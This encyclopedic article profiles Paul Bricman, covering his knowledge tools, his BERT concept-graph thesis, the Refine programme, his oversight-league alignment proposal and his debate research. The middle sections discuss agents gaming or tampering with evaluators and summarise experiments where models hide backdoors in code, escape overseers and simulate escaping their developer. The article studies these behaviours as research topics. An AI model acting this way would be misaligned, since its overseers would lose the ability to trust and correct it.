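# Paul Bricman: from knowledge tools to AI alignment research and Straumli

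## Studies and early tools for thinking

Paul Bricman is a software developer and AI researcher. He began with open-source programs for note-taking and learning, and since 2022 he has worked on making advanced AI systems safe. His earliest program, semantica, dates from October 2018, and flashcard and note-taking tools followed from early 2021. In May 2022 he published his first post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers share work, and in July the University of Groningen in the Netherlands added his bachelor's thesis to its archive. He also joined Refine that year, a three-month incubator hosted by the company Conjecture, where he explored the proposals collected in *Hypothesis Subspace*. He then studied debate between AI systems as a way to reach the truth, and later founded two companies, Straumli and Noema Research.

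A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Such models can turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it in a space where similar meanings are close together. Related models do the same for images. Bricman's early tools rely almost entirely on embeddings. His later research concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In this research, the agent is the AI system that acts and learns, and the evaluator is the system that scores the agent's behaviour or results during training.

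### Studies

Few documents cover Bricman's education. The University of Groningen's archive lists his *Nested State Clouds* (2022) as a bachelor's thesis in the Artificial Intelligence programme, supervised by Herbert Jaeger and Jacolien van Rij-Tange.

A Paul Andrei Bricman also wrote an earlier paper, giving his affiliation as George Coșbuc National College, a secondary school in Bucharest. He is very likely the Groningen student, though neither document says so. The student's email address has the initials P. A., and the conceptarium write-up (discussed below) switches to the first person when giving the tool a Romanian name.

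*CocoNet* (Bricman and Ionescu, 2018) describes a neural network trained to memorise a single picture. The network takes the position of a pixel as input and returns its colour. Because it learns a smooth function over the whole image, it can also redraw the picture at a larger size or with less noise, and it needs no collection of training images. On small noisy images, it roughly tied with the best standard filter. When enlarging five test pictures fourfold, it did better than ordinary bicubic interpolation on three and worse on two, by the usual measure of pixel error.

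### The conceptarium

The conceptarium, Bricman's personal knowledge base, is the centre of what he calls thoughtware, his software for thinking, learning and note-taking. He explains it at length in an undated write-up, *conceptarium*. Screenshots on paulbricman's *Conceptarium* page on GitHub are dated 1 February 2022, so a working version existed by then.

Each entry, or document, is a short text or an image. The user doesn't add a title, file name, tags or links to other documents. The program automatically attaches an embedding, a timestamp and an activation.

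The embedding depends only on the document's contents. Bricman compares it to a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. For both, the same input always gives the same result. But replacing one word with a synonym changes the hash completely and the embedding very little.

The timestamp is simpler and becomes useful when combined with the embedding. A user can pick a region of the embedding space and follow how their notes on that subject changed over the years, or look for the early note that a cluster grew from.

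Activation comes from ACT-R, a model of human memory in cognitive psychology that gives each memory a number for how likely a person is to recall it. The number depends mainly on how recently and how often the person has used the memory, and on how well it fits the situation. Flashcard programs such as Anki use similar models to schedule reviews, aiming to keep each memory above a threshold. In the conceptarium, a new document starts with high activation and loses it over time. Bricman pictures the documents as dots that start bright red and turn blue as they cool. In this picture, a search sends a wave of heat from the query that warms nearby dots. The dots never disappear, because users can add documents but not delete them.

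Bricman also proposed using such a number in an "antimemory" system, which would search for documents that are relevant to the current subject but that the user has probably forgotten. Most programs would instead use the number to put familiar items first. He reasoned that showing users a thought they already have in mind is wasted effort.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a user searches for ways to keep a city cool in summer, and two notes match. The user wrote note A, on street trees, yesterday. They wrote note B, on courtyard houses, two years ago and have not looked at it since. Bricman's write-up contains no ranking formula, so this example uses an invented one: similarity × (1 − activation).

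| Note | Similarity to query | Activation | Rank in ordinary search | Antimemory score | Rank in antimemory search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, street trees | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.82 × 0.10 = 0.082 | 2 |
| B, courtyard houses | 0.74 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.74 × 0.90 = 0.666 | 1 |

Ordinary search ranks results only by their similarity to the query, so the trees come first. Antimemory search puts the courtyards first by a wide margin, although they match the query slightly less well.

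Activation is only a rough guide to what the user remembers, because it tracks what they do inside the program. People have little reason to search for an idea they know by heart, so its activation would sink and antimemory search would keep returning it as something forgotten.

### A philosophy of notes

Bricman contrasted the conceptarium with Roam Research, Obsidian and Logseq, where users link notes by hand into a network, or knowledge graph. He expressed his disagreement with their approach in four principles.

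The first is that everything is interconnected. Links made by hand take time and are limited in number. In a shared space, every document is already some distance from every other, and Bricman held that direction matters as well as distance. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen" or from "actor" to "actress", so the direction from one note to another encodes something about how they relate.

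This is the most ambitious of the four claims and the easiest to doubt. A person who links two notes usually knows why. For example, one may contradict the other or provide evidence for it. The distance between notes does not record this reason, and two notes that disagree about the same subject may well be close together. Direction might record it, but Bricman granted that nobody had yet found a way to visualise such high-dimensional layouts, let alone understand them. Until readers can interpret these relations, a plain link is more useful to them.

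His second principle is that thoughts are not atomic. Users of linked notes often try to limit each note to one indivisible idea. Bricman wanted people to be able to select any fragment, such as half a sentence or a corner of a picture, and search from there. The same document could then lead to different results depending on which part interested the reader. This seems an advantage over fixed links, since writers can't foresee which phrase will matter later.

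The third principle, "you are not your thoughts," concerns the user more than the software. A conceptarium holds samples of thought, much as a herbarium holds samples of plants. Bricman believed that individual insights result more from chance than from personal merit, and that storing them in a separate container helps people take them less personally. In his analogy, people can influence the general climate of their minds but not the weather from one moment to the next.

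Last, he argued that tools should be building blocks with common nouns for names. "Conceptarium", like "herbarium", names a type of thing rather than a brand such as "Roam Research". He put this into practice with a small server that had a handful of functions, mostly for saving and finding documents, so that other developers could build on it without managing embeddings themselves. Bricman designed it to run even on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, although according to the installation notes for *conceptarium*, owners of such machines should install a custom-built version of one of its main components.

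He also wrote short fictional scenes, presented as visions of the future, about people using programs built on this work. An "ideoscope" would measure how widely a person's notes had spread through the space over a given period, to check whether their reading had become too narrow or too scattered. A "credograph", meant for cognitive behavioural therapy, would map a harmful belief together with the beliefs that support or contradict it, then generate new statements that contradict the harmful one and reinforce the others as much as possible.

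### The other tools

Semantica is the oldest of the group. The open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to 20 October 2018 and the last change to September 2021. Semantica applies word embeddings to creative thinking, and Bricman said it was where he had worked out the idea that directions in the embedding space carry meaning.

Autocards followed on 13 February 2021. It generates flashcards from text for spaced-repetition programs such as Anki. According to Ecosyste.ms' *autocards* entry, Bricman adapted it from a question generator by the developer Suraj Patil.

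Dual is an assistant for Obsidian. Users can ask it a question in ordinary language, or request notes on a topic or notes that fit a description, and it answers from their own collection. Ecosyste.ms' *dual-obsidian-client* entry lists the code under Bricman's account, and he mentions Dual alongside autocards in the conceptarium write-up. An automated software directory, MeshKore's *dual-obsidian-client* (2026), dates the project's last activity to 16 January 2022. Obsidian was one of the programs whose philosophy Bricman rejected, but his add-on for it drew more attention than semantica or autocards.

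Bricman described *lexiscore* as a nutritional label for "food for thought". It scores articles, bookmarked pages, PDFs and e-books by how much they are likely to teach a particular person, and it treats surprising ideas as the sign of a valuable text. To estimate what would surprise someone, the program needs a running conceptarium, whose notes stand in for what that person knows. Gaps in the notes therefore make the score less accurate. For example, it might rate a school textbook highly for a doctor who never writes down basic anatomy. Surprise is also an imperfect measure of value, since a false claim can surprise a reader as much as a true one.

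There is little evidence of how much people used these tools. Ecosyste.ms records 240 stars for Dual, 132 for autocards and 34 for semantica, but a star is only a bookmark on GitHub, so it indicates interest rather than regular use. Forks are copies that other developers make to change or build on a program. Autocards has 19, Dual has 7 and semantica has none, which is few for tools meant to be building blocks. Bricman's write-up of the conceptarium reports no trial with users, so whether antimemory search helps anyone think better remains untested. On 5 May 2023 he archived the repositories of the conceptarium and his *Lexiscore*, which made them read-only.

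### From notes to models and beliefs

By then Bricman had turned to interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside an AI model. His thesis used the same raw material as the conceptarium, but he wanted to extract from a language model the kind of concept map that Obsidian users draw by hand.

Bricman took BERT, a widely used language model, and a hand-picked list of 100 concepts. For each concept, he searched a corpus of 11,038 books for every passage that contained the word. BERT gives each occurrence its own embedding of 768 numbers, because "fruit" means something slightly different in each sentence, so a concept becomes a cloud of points. He proposed that a broad concept's cloud should engulf a narrow one's, because "fruit" covers everything "apple" can mean and more.

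To compare the clouds, he summarised each as a conceptor, a matrix that records how far the cloud spreads in each direction. The conceptor is C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, where R is the cloud's correlation matrix, I is the identity matrix and α controls how much detail is kept. Its values range from near 0 in directions with almost no spread to near 1 in directions with a wide spread. Strictly, one concept is more abstract than another only if its conceptor is larger in every direction, but noisy data almost never meet that condition. Bricman therefore subtracted the second concept's conceptor from the first's and averaged the eigenvalues of the result, which are the amounts by which it stretches space along its own axes. A positive average meant the first concept was more abstract. A search procedure then added and removed arrows between concepts to build a graph that reflected these comparisons and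 was sparse enough to read.

The program worked fairly well on small sets of words. It placed "apple" under "fruit" and "orange juice" under "juice". In another run, though, it placed "carrot" and "potato" directly under "food" and skipped "vegetable". Bricman blamed the scoring rule, which favours abrupt jumps in abstraction, and acknowledged that it was extremely hard to get sensible output with more than a handful of concepts.

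A deeper problem is that averaging the eigenvalues reduces each concept to a single score for overall spread. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so the average for a difference of two conceptors depends only on the difference between two totals, one for each concept. The method ranks concepts by these totals without checking whether one cloud contains the other, so it would rank "fruit" against "galaxy" in the same way as "fruit" against "apple". Whenever "food" has a higher total than "vegetable", an arrow from "food" to "potato" must score higher than an arrow from "vegetable" to "potato", which is the error Bricman observed. He suggested other measures for future work, including the median and the ratio of positive to negative eigenvalues, which would not reduce to one score per concept in the same way.

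Two months before the thesis entered the archive, Bricman had tried to infer people's beliefs from their writing, using Twitter posts as test material. He described the attempt in his first LessWrong post, *Value extraction via language model abduction*. Of three approaches, those based on embeddings and on language models looked the most promising. Finding the beliefs was difficult. One automatic filter for bold claims picked out the phrase "that's awesome". Many real claims made sense only inside a thread of replies, so Bricman and his collaborators rewrote them by hand to stand alone. They had also planned to generate the opposite of each claim automatically, but did it by hand because that was faster. When a reader asked about automating these steps, Bricman agreed that the manual ones were "huge sources of experimenter bias", but said automation would bring more noise and need more computing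 power.

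## The Refine programme and oversight leagues

In August 2022, a month after the University of Groningen archived his thesis, Bricman joined Refine's first cohort. Adam Shimi, who led a team at Conjecture studying how alignment research makes progress, ran the programme. He wanted more people to do conceptual research, which tries to work out what the alignment problem is and what could solve it. He also wanted them to develop their own ideas instead of extending someone else's.

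Shimi explained why in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought that none of the existing approaches looked like a full solution and that the field therefore needed many different attempts. Most training programmes paired newcomers with established researchers, and the newcomers absorbed their mentors' view of the problem. People who worked alone avoided this but got almost no feedback. At Refine, Shimi would give feedback on everyone's ideas as a generalist with no research agenda to pass on.

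The programme began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and how they apply to alignment. For the remaining ten weeks, participants came up with ideas, wrote about them and discussed them with Shimi, who looked at each idea's assumptions, interesting parts and limits. Participants then either developed the idea or wrote it up and moved on to another. Five established researchers agreed to judge at least some of the results.

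Refine started in France and moved to Conjecture's offices in London. The call for applications offered a stipend of about $3,000 a month after tax, and Conjecture also covered travel and housing. The money came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which is run by EA Funds and makes grants for work on reducing catastrophic risks. The LTFF later gave Bricman a grant of his own.

The other participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake and Linda Linsefors. Without specifying who was who, Shimi said that two of the five already had deep contact with the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

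### Why Refine ended after one group

On 24 November 2022, a few weeks after the programme finished, Shimi announced that he was not planning another. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its original goal of producing researchers with radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, and one had found a neglected way to help the field grow. The last felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly. Shimi did not name the participants, so it is unclear which description fits Bricman.

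Shimi was happier with the other results. The participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for alignment research. In an exit survey, they all said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. But people who have just received three months of pay and personal attention are likely to answer generously. The score of zero is more convincing, because Shimi had every reason to want a better one.

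He blamed several of his own choices. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were alike in many ways. He could have selected more strongly for people ready to do independent research straight away, and he could have made participants look for flaws in their models of alignment much earlier.

A second attempt would therefore have needed more work, and Shimi had come to doubt that the goal was worth it. He argued that training new researchers leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation, and he preferred to work on it himself. SERI MATS, a programme that matches newcomers with mentors, was already producing more conceptual researchers. In the comments under *What I Learned Running Refine*, he wrote that MATS would probably leave a gap in reaching people with very different backgrounds.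 He thought PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings in researchers from other fields, might fill it.

### The oversight league

Bricman wrote several posts during this period. *Refine*, Ruby and Bagiński's index of posts about the programme, lists his *Benchmarking Proposals on Risk Scenarios*, whose title suggests a way to check alignment proposals against specific things that could go wrong. Most of his other posts belong to *Hypothesis Subspace*, which he opened with the oversight league. This is a training scheme in which an agent and an evaluator improve by trying to beat each other, with extra help for the evaluator.

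The evaluator could resemble the reward models that companies use to train chatbots. A reward model learns from people's ratings and then scores new answers so that people don't have to. In an oversight league, though, the evaluator would keep learning for as long as the agent did. It could score either the agent's behaviour or the consequences it predicts.

Bricman's argument rests on five assumptions, which he named as follows:

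1. **"AGI Hard, Human Values Harder."** AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. People are unlikely to find an exact definition of human values before they deploy AI powerful enough to transform the world, so they will have to rely on an imperfect evaluator.
2. **"Linear Capability Ordering."** A sufficiently capable agent can game any evaluator that stays the same, meaning that it can earn a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. An agent that keeps improving faster than its evaluator will eventually be able to game it too. An evaluator's "capability" here means its ability to prevent this.
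3. **"Humans Are Not True Gamers."** People can't become better evaluators at an unlimited rate, so a capable enough agent would eventually game them as well.
4. **"Zone of Proximal Development."** An agent can learn from challenging an evaluator that is slightly ahead of it, but the range of useful leads is fairly small.
5. **"Point of No Return."** Even a minor lead for the agent is catastrophic, because the agent can use it to secure a lasting advantage without the evaluator noticing.

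Bricman concluded from these that the evaluator must keep improving at least as fast as the agent. Since people can't keep up that pace, the process has to be automatic.

An example with invented numbers shows why the rate matters so much. If the evaluator starts 2 units ahead, and each round of training adds 1.0 unit to the agent and 0.9 to the evaluator, the evaluator's lead after n rounds is 2 − 0.1n.

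| Round | Agent | Evaluator | Evaluator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 21 | 31.0 | 30.9 | −0.1 |

The evaluator's lead is gone after 20 rounds, and by Bricman's fifth assumption the next round is a disaster, even though the evaluator is by then far better than when it started. Doubling its head start to 4 units would only delay this until round 40. If the evaluator improved by an extra 0.1 per round, its lead would stay at 2 units indefinitely. With an extra 0.3, the lead would grow to 6 units after 20 rounds, which might be too large for the agent to learn anything. The designers would therefore have to keep the lead within a narrow range, and Bricman did not explain how they could measure it.

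### How the two sides train

Bricman took the contest from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes fake pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones, and each gets better because the other does. He took the league from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's training included "exploiters", opponents whose purpose was to find weaknesses in other players.

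Two of Bricman's five training signals apply to both sides. A third, future exploitation, applies only to the evaluator, and he meant the last two mainly for the evaluator.

| Signal | Who learns | What happens | Inspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present exploitation | Both | Each side plays the other's latest version | AlphaStar's "main exploiters" |
| Past exploitation | Both | Each side plays a mixture of the other's older versions, so that it remembers old tricks and weaknesses | AlphaStar's "league exploiters" |
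| Future exploitation | Evaluator | The evaluator avoids changes that the agent could easily counter within its next few updates | Unrolled GANs, which look several training steps ahead |
| Adversarial robustness | Evaluator | The evaluator trains on examples with tiny changes chosen to cause the largest errors | Work on image classifiers |
| Contrastive dreaming | Evaluator | The evaluator trains on examples that trick it into giving very high scores | DeepDream |

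Contrastive dreaming was, as far as Bricman knew, a new idea. DeepDream changes a picture to make an image classifier increasingly certain that it shows, for example, a dog. The result is full of dog-like shapes but looks nothing like a real dog. Bricman wanted to do the same to the evaluator by searching for whatever it scores highest and adding that to the training data as a bad example. If the evaluator scored plans for running a hospital, the search might find one in which every patient leaves ill but is recorded as cured. Contrastive dreaming assumes that the top-scoring example is always a fake. As the evaluator improves, the search could also find a genuinely excellent plan, and training would then teach the evaluator to reject it.

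Future exploitation carries a different risk because it requires running more advanced versions of the agent before the evaluator is ready for them. Bricman proposed doing this in a sealed environment. The agent might still tamper with the update that comes out, but he thought it unlikely that it could do so without the evaluator detecting it. This assumes the evaluator can already catch the agent, which is what the training is supposed to ensure.

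He was also not very worried about collusion. The evaluator is trained to score accurately, so generous scores earn it no reward, and both sides can't win at once. He called the evaluator "resource-hungry" but considered the overall penalty for safety negligible, because the scheme sets no upper limit on how capable the agent can become. This reasoning addresses lost capability but not computing costs, for which he gave no estimate.

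### Objections from readers

Even if the evaluator stays ahead forever, it might be measuring the wrong thing. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on LessWrong, asked what connects the property the evaluator selects for with actual alignment. He worried that the scheme would produce a capable agent devoted to a goal that is merely easy to measure. For example, it is often easier to measure what makes a person press the Like button than what that person really wants.

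Bricman replied that the scheme splits the problem into aligning the agent with the evaluator and aligning the evaluator with people. Researchers know how to do the first, he said, because the evaluator runs on a computer. For the second, he relied on a fixed set of good examples that humans provide at the start and a growing set of bad examples from the agent's tricks. He agreed that the evaluator's lack of contact with people was a shortcoming, and considered letting it request more good examples from them during training.

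Shimi had raised the related problem that many different evaluators could fit the same initial examples, and Bricman had no argument that training would produce the one people want. Suppose the examples show a household robot tidying rooms to its owner's satisfaction. They fit both the goal of a tidy room and the goal of a room that looks tidy from the door. If the agent starts pushing clothes under the bed, the evaluator can learn from this only if something marks it as a bad example, and the initial examples may not be enough to do that.

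In response, Bricman acknowledged that he was not sure the agent's pressure would push the evaluator all the way to an accurate representation of human preferences. He saw GANs as evidence on both sides. Using only a goal that is easy to measure, they produce pictures much closer to real ones than random noise is, but those pictures still contain visible flaws.

The comparison makes the league look better than it is, however. A GAN has a large collection of real pictures to learn from, and it succeeds if its new pictures look as if they belong in that collection. Bricman wanted the evaluator to judge situations that its starting examples don't cover, including actions by an agent more capable than any human. If the evaluator treated everything the agent did as fake, as a GAN treats its generated pictures, it would also mark down good behaviour that no human had demonstrated.

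Another commenter disputed the second assumption, that evaluators and agents can share a single ranking. The counterexample was an evaluator whose only rule is to reject any agent whose source code matches that of one highly capable agent. Almost every other agent can game this evaluator, so it belongs near the bottom of the ranking, yet it stops an agent that can game even a very strong evaluator.

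Bricman called this assumption the most fragile of the five, though he wondered whether his training procedure could produce such an odd evaluator. His doubt about the example is fair, but ordinary differences in skill cause the same problem. He had already considered an evaluator that is ahead of the agent in some kinds of interaction and behind in others, and under his fifth assumption, being behind in just one kind could be enough for disaster.

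### Measuring oversight between unequal players

Later experiments with language models give some idea of how much these differences matter. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping its oversight. In Mafia, villagers look for a hidden killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another inspects it. Wargames simulates an AI trying to escape from the company that built it.

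Each model received separate Elo ratings, as used in chess, for its skill as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game. If the Guard is rated E_G and the Houdini E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability. They calculated how likely oversight was to succeed when the strongest model was 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. The calculation allows for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with a 70% chance each would both succeed 49% of the time.

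| Game | As general ability rises | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 9.4% |

These results count against a single ranking, since the same gap in general ability led to very different chances in different games. They also suggest that gaming is better described as a probability than as a threshold an agent crosses once. Even so, the overseer usually lost in three of the four games, and its chances fell further against stronger systems.

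Wargames had the worst result even though greater ability helped only the Guards, presumably because the Houdinis started far ahead. As in the example with invented numbers, the result depends on both the starting gap and the rate of improvement.

Debate, which Bricman himself took up after Refine, did best. This suggests that the choice of game can give the overseer some of the advantage he hoped to create with extra training. But on one of the four sets of questions, judges barely improved with general ability, and the researchers assumed that the debaters would not work together to deceive the judge. Engels and colleagues also used finished models instead of training the two sides against each other, so their experiments don't show whether an oversight league would keep its evaluator ahead.

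### The rest of the sequence

The next two posts contain separate proposals. An "ideological inference engine" would start from a written statement of human values, use a language model to extend it to new situations, and score an agent's behaviour against the growing text. "Representational tethers" would train a model to form internal representations that another program can translate into human ones, such as written language, and back with little loss. Bricman noted that the translator might use ordinary words as a secret code, so readable text would not guarantee that people understood the model.

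*Boolean Primitives for Coupled Optimizers*, one of the later posts, takes its title from basic logical operations such as AND and OR. *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice* (Bricman, 2022) discusses priors, the built-in preferences that lead a learning system to favour some solutions over others. Garrett Baker, a reader, pointed out that the post left out an important prior, a preference for solutions that a small circuit can compute.

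The two remaining posts return to the objections to the oversight league. In *Interlude* (2022), Bricman described AI training as a stack of optimizers, in which people design a process that improves a trainer, which improves a model. He conceded that his proposals had only pushed the problem one step up this stack, and credited Steiner's comment for this point.

A week later, in *(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers*, Bricman (2022) suggested running an oversight league many times with different samples of the starting examples to see whether the resulting evaluators agree, a test that bears on Shimi's objection. If leaving out certain examples changes the outcome a lot, people should put more effort into that part of the data. He accepted that agreement would only slightly raise the odds of having found the right values, since a scheme can lead to the same wrong answer every time.

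## The debate grant and the work on truth

In November 2022, after Refine, Bricman turned to debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can tell which answer is right. The LTFF, which had paid for Refine, now funded him directly. A third-party list of grants dates the award to 2022 and puts it at $50,182, for a one-year stipend and computing costs for research on AI safety via debate with language models. That was more than the fund's average grant of about $37,000. *April 2023*, the fund's report on the period since January 2022, puts its total payments at $12.16 million across 327 grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

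The main product was *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, a booklet of about a hundred pages by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues on how a machine could search for truth by arguing with itself. Bricman, Feeney and Bezou Vrakatseli (2023) announced it on 1 July in a post of the same title. Bricman had started alone, but in March 2023 Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli, Thomas Feeney and Yimeng Xie joined him through AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms small research teams, to examine his assumptions and test his software. Feeney is a philosophy professor at the University of Saint Thomas. Stability AI, known for its image generators, provided the computing power for training.

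### Debate as a method

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two systems, both trained to win, answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them was more truthful and useful. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. If one system presents a long calculation with a mistake, the other only has to point to the faulty line, and the judge only has to check it. In a small experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two competing debaters picked the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Judging was still a weak point for language models in 2025. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) describes them as excellent debaters that do not work as evaluators.

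Bricman had an algorithm choose the winner instead of a human judge. He was also less concerned about dishonest debaters, because he reasoned that if both sides argue as hard as they can, the position that is easier to defend should win more often, whatever the debaters "believe".

### How ArgRank scores an argument

An automatic judge can't assume that the two sides share any premises, so a debater could try to win by contradicting everything. Bricman addressed this by rewarding coherence. A side does well if its statements support one another and hold up against attack. His algorithm for measuring this, ArgRank, has three steps.

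ArgRank first compares every statement in the debate with every other, using a language model trained to tell whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. If the model's raw scores for implication and contradiction are s and c, the link between the two statements has the weight eˢ / (eˢ + eᶜ). A weight near 1 means strong support, one near 0 means an attack, and 0.5 is neutral. ArgRank then runs PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, on the resulting network. Each statement's rating depends on the ratings of the statements linked to it, so support from a well-supported statement counts for more. Finally, ArgRank averages the ratings of each side's statements and rescales the averages to add up to 1.

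Wachsmuth, Stein and Ajjour had already ranked arguments this way. They adapted PageRank to rate an argument's relevance by how often other arguments reuse its conclusion as a premise, and their scores correlated with people's average judgements.

An example with invented weights shows how the calculation works. Side A says that the town should close Mill Street to cars (A1) and that cars make the street dangerous (A2). Side B replies that the street is safe and should stay open (B1).

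| From | To A1 | To A2 | To B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.9 | – | 0.1 |
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |

With PageRank's usual settings, A1 gets 0.43, A2 gets 0.41 and B1 gets 0.16. After averaging and rescaling, side A wins by 0.73 to 0.27.

The same example shows a flaw in ArgRank, which can detect that a statement attacks one claim more than another but not that it attacks them all. Standard PageRank passes on a fixed share of each statement's authority, divided in proportion to the weights of its links. B1 attacks A1 and A2 equally, so each gets half of what B1 passes on. Changing both of B1's weights from 0.1 to 0.9, as if it endorsed the other side, would leave every rating the same.

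### Training DebateGPT

Bricman used these scores to train DebateGPT, a language model that writes the statements for every side of a debate. For each practice debate, the program randomly picks the number of sides, the number of rounds, and some neutral facts. A side gains if its statements fit these facts, which is meant to keep the debate grounded in reality.

Each side's reward depends mostly on its own score and partly on the other sides' scores, so that the model learns to handle allies and rivals. For example, if a side scores 0.8, its opponent scores 0.2, and the program has drawn weights of 1.1 and −0.3, the side's reward is 1.1 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.82. Statements that fail simple checks of form earn nothing. After a batch of debates, the program updates the model to make high-scoring statements more likely, discards the debates and generates new ones.

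Because the model plays against itself, its opponents improve whenever it does. Bricman expected it to become something like a lawyer who can argue for any client, and hoped that the biases of opposing lawyers would cancel out. He also saw that it might lose the ability to beat older, simpler tactics. Keeping earlier versions as opponents, as in his oversight leagues, could have prevented this, but he did not do so for DebateGPT.

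He then proposed defensibility, a measure of how hard a position is to defeat. A debater's power is its computing resources multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. The defensibility δ(A) of a position A is the smallest number d for which some challenger with d times the defender's power reliably wins. A position with δ = 10 reliably loses only to opponents with at least ten times the defender's power, while a tenth of the defender's power is enough to beat one with δ = 0.1. Bricman imagined searching for the alignment proposal, or even the moral outlook, with the highest defensibility. But he and his colleagues did not measure it for any actual position, and the number would mean little unless the judge picked the right winners.

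### What the tests found

The team first tested the language models that supply ArgRank's weights. They wrote 100 valid arguments of the form "If the dog detects an intruder, it barks. It does not bark. So it does not detect an intruder." They also wrote 100 invalid ones that started the same way but continued "It does not detect an intruder. So it does not bark," which doesn't follow because the dog might bark at a cat. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the smallest model, with 22 million parameters, scored about 0.7 at telling them apart. Scores fell steadily with size, though the team had expected larger models to do better, and the largest model, with 304 million parameters, scored about 0.48.

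Even the small model's success had little to do with logic. When the team rearranged the sentences so that the form stayed valid but the content became odd, as in "If the dog detects an intruder, it does not bark", the accuracy of models of every size dropped to roughly chance. The models were apparently judging whether a conclusion sounded sensible. This is a serious problem for a debate judge, which should be able to recognise a good argument for a surprising claim.

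To test ArgRank as a whole, the team next generated 35 debates with ChatGPT, and three members who had not taken part in this step voted on who won each one. ArgRank agreed with the majority in 19 debates (54%), which is close to chance. ASPIC+, an established formal system for analysing arguments, agreed in 28 (80%). The comparison favours ASPIC+, because a person had to translate each debate into formal arguments and decide which of two conflicting premises should take priority. Some of its agreement with the majority may therefore reflect that person's judgement.

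The trained DebateGPT won 38 of 64 debates (59%) against the model it started from. A fair coin would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so the improvement could be luck. The team also seems to have used ArgRank to decide the winners. If so, even a clear victory would show only that the model had learned to score well on ArgRank, which is not the same as arguing well.

In another encouraging result, four sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, debated one another, and the largest came out with a 94% chance of beating the smallest. The scores therefore track something that tends to improve with size, though the second-largest model ranked below the third-largest.

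### Would a perfect version find the truth?

In the last chapter, the team set these problems aside and asked what the method could achieve with flawless engineering and unlimited computing power. They treated a claim as true if and only if there is no coherent challenge to it. Suppose someone thinks their keys are on the ledge. The only challenge would be a ledge without keys, so looking for that challenge is the same as checking the claim.

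Half of this definition is easy to accept, since a challenge that nobody can answer is a reason to think a claim false. The other half requires that such a challenge exist for every false claim, even if nobody has found it yet. A challenge to a claim is a reason to accept its opposite, so the definition implies that every truth has a sufficient reason. This is the principle of sufficient reason, which the philosopher Leibniz named in the seventeenth century.

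The team defended the principle partly by pointing out how hard it is to refute. Anyone who presents a truth that has no reason must show that it is true, and in doing so risks supplying a reason. But this argument confuses evidence that something is true with an explanation of why it is true. The click of a Geiger counter is good evidence that an atom has just decayed, but it doesn't explain why the atom decayed at that moment. A truth-seeking machine needs only evidence, while Leibniz's principle is about explanations. The team also cited experiments by Partington, Vesga and Nichols in which people consistently assumed that facts have explanations, even unknowable ones. Those results are evidence about how people think, and the team accepted that they had not proved the principle.

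The team found other obstacles that would remain even if it holds. A debate might never end. A debater with unlimited resources could invent an entire consistent world in which its false claim is true. And users could check the machine's answers only against what they already know, which gives them little reason to trust it on anything new. They concluded that a machine can't deliver certain knowledge on request, and that a working DebateGPT should help people explore arguments instead of settling them.

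People who debate also rely on unstated assumptions. One training example for the sentence-comparing models treats "a girl is making a snow angel" as implying that she is outside, which is reasonable only because everyone assumes that snow angels are made outdoors. ArgRank inherits thousands of such assumptions from its training data, and no debater can argue against them because its models never change.

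### Reception

Charlie Steiner, who had also questioned the oversight league, asked for a "version for engineers" that explained how Bricman built the reward and ran the training, and what happened. He thought the scoring algorithm was clever but took a lot of compute to run, and he saw no demonstration that the training had made the model better at arguing, a judgment the numbers support.

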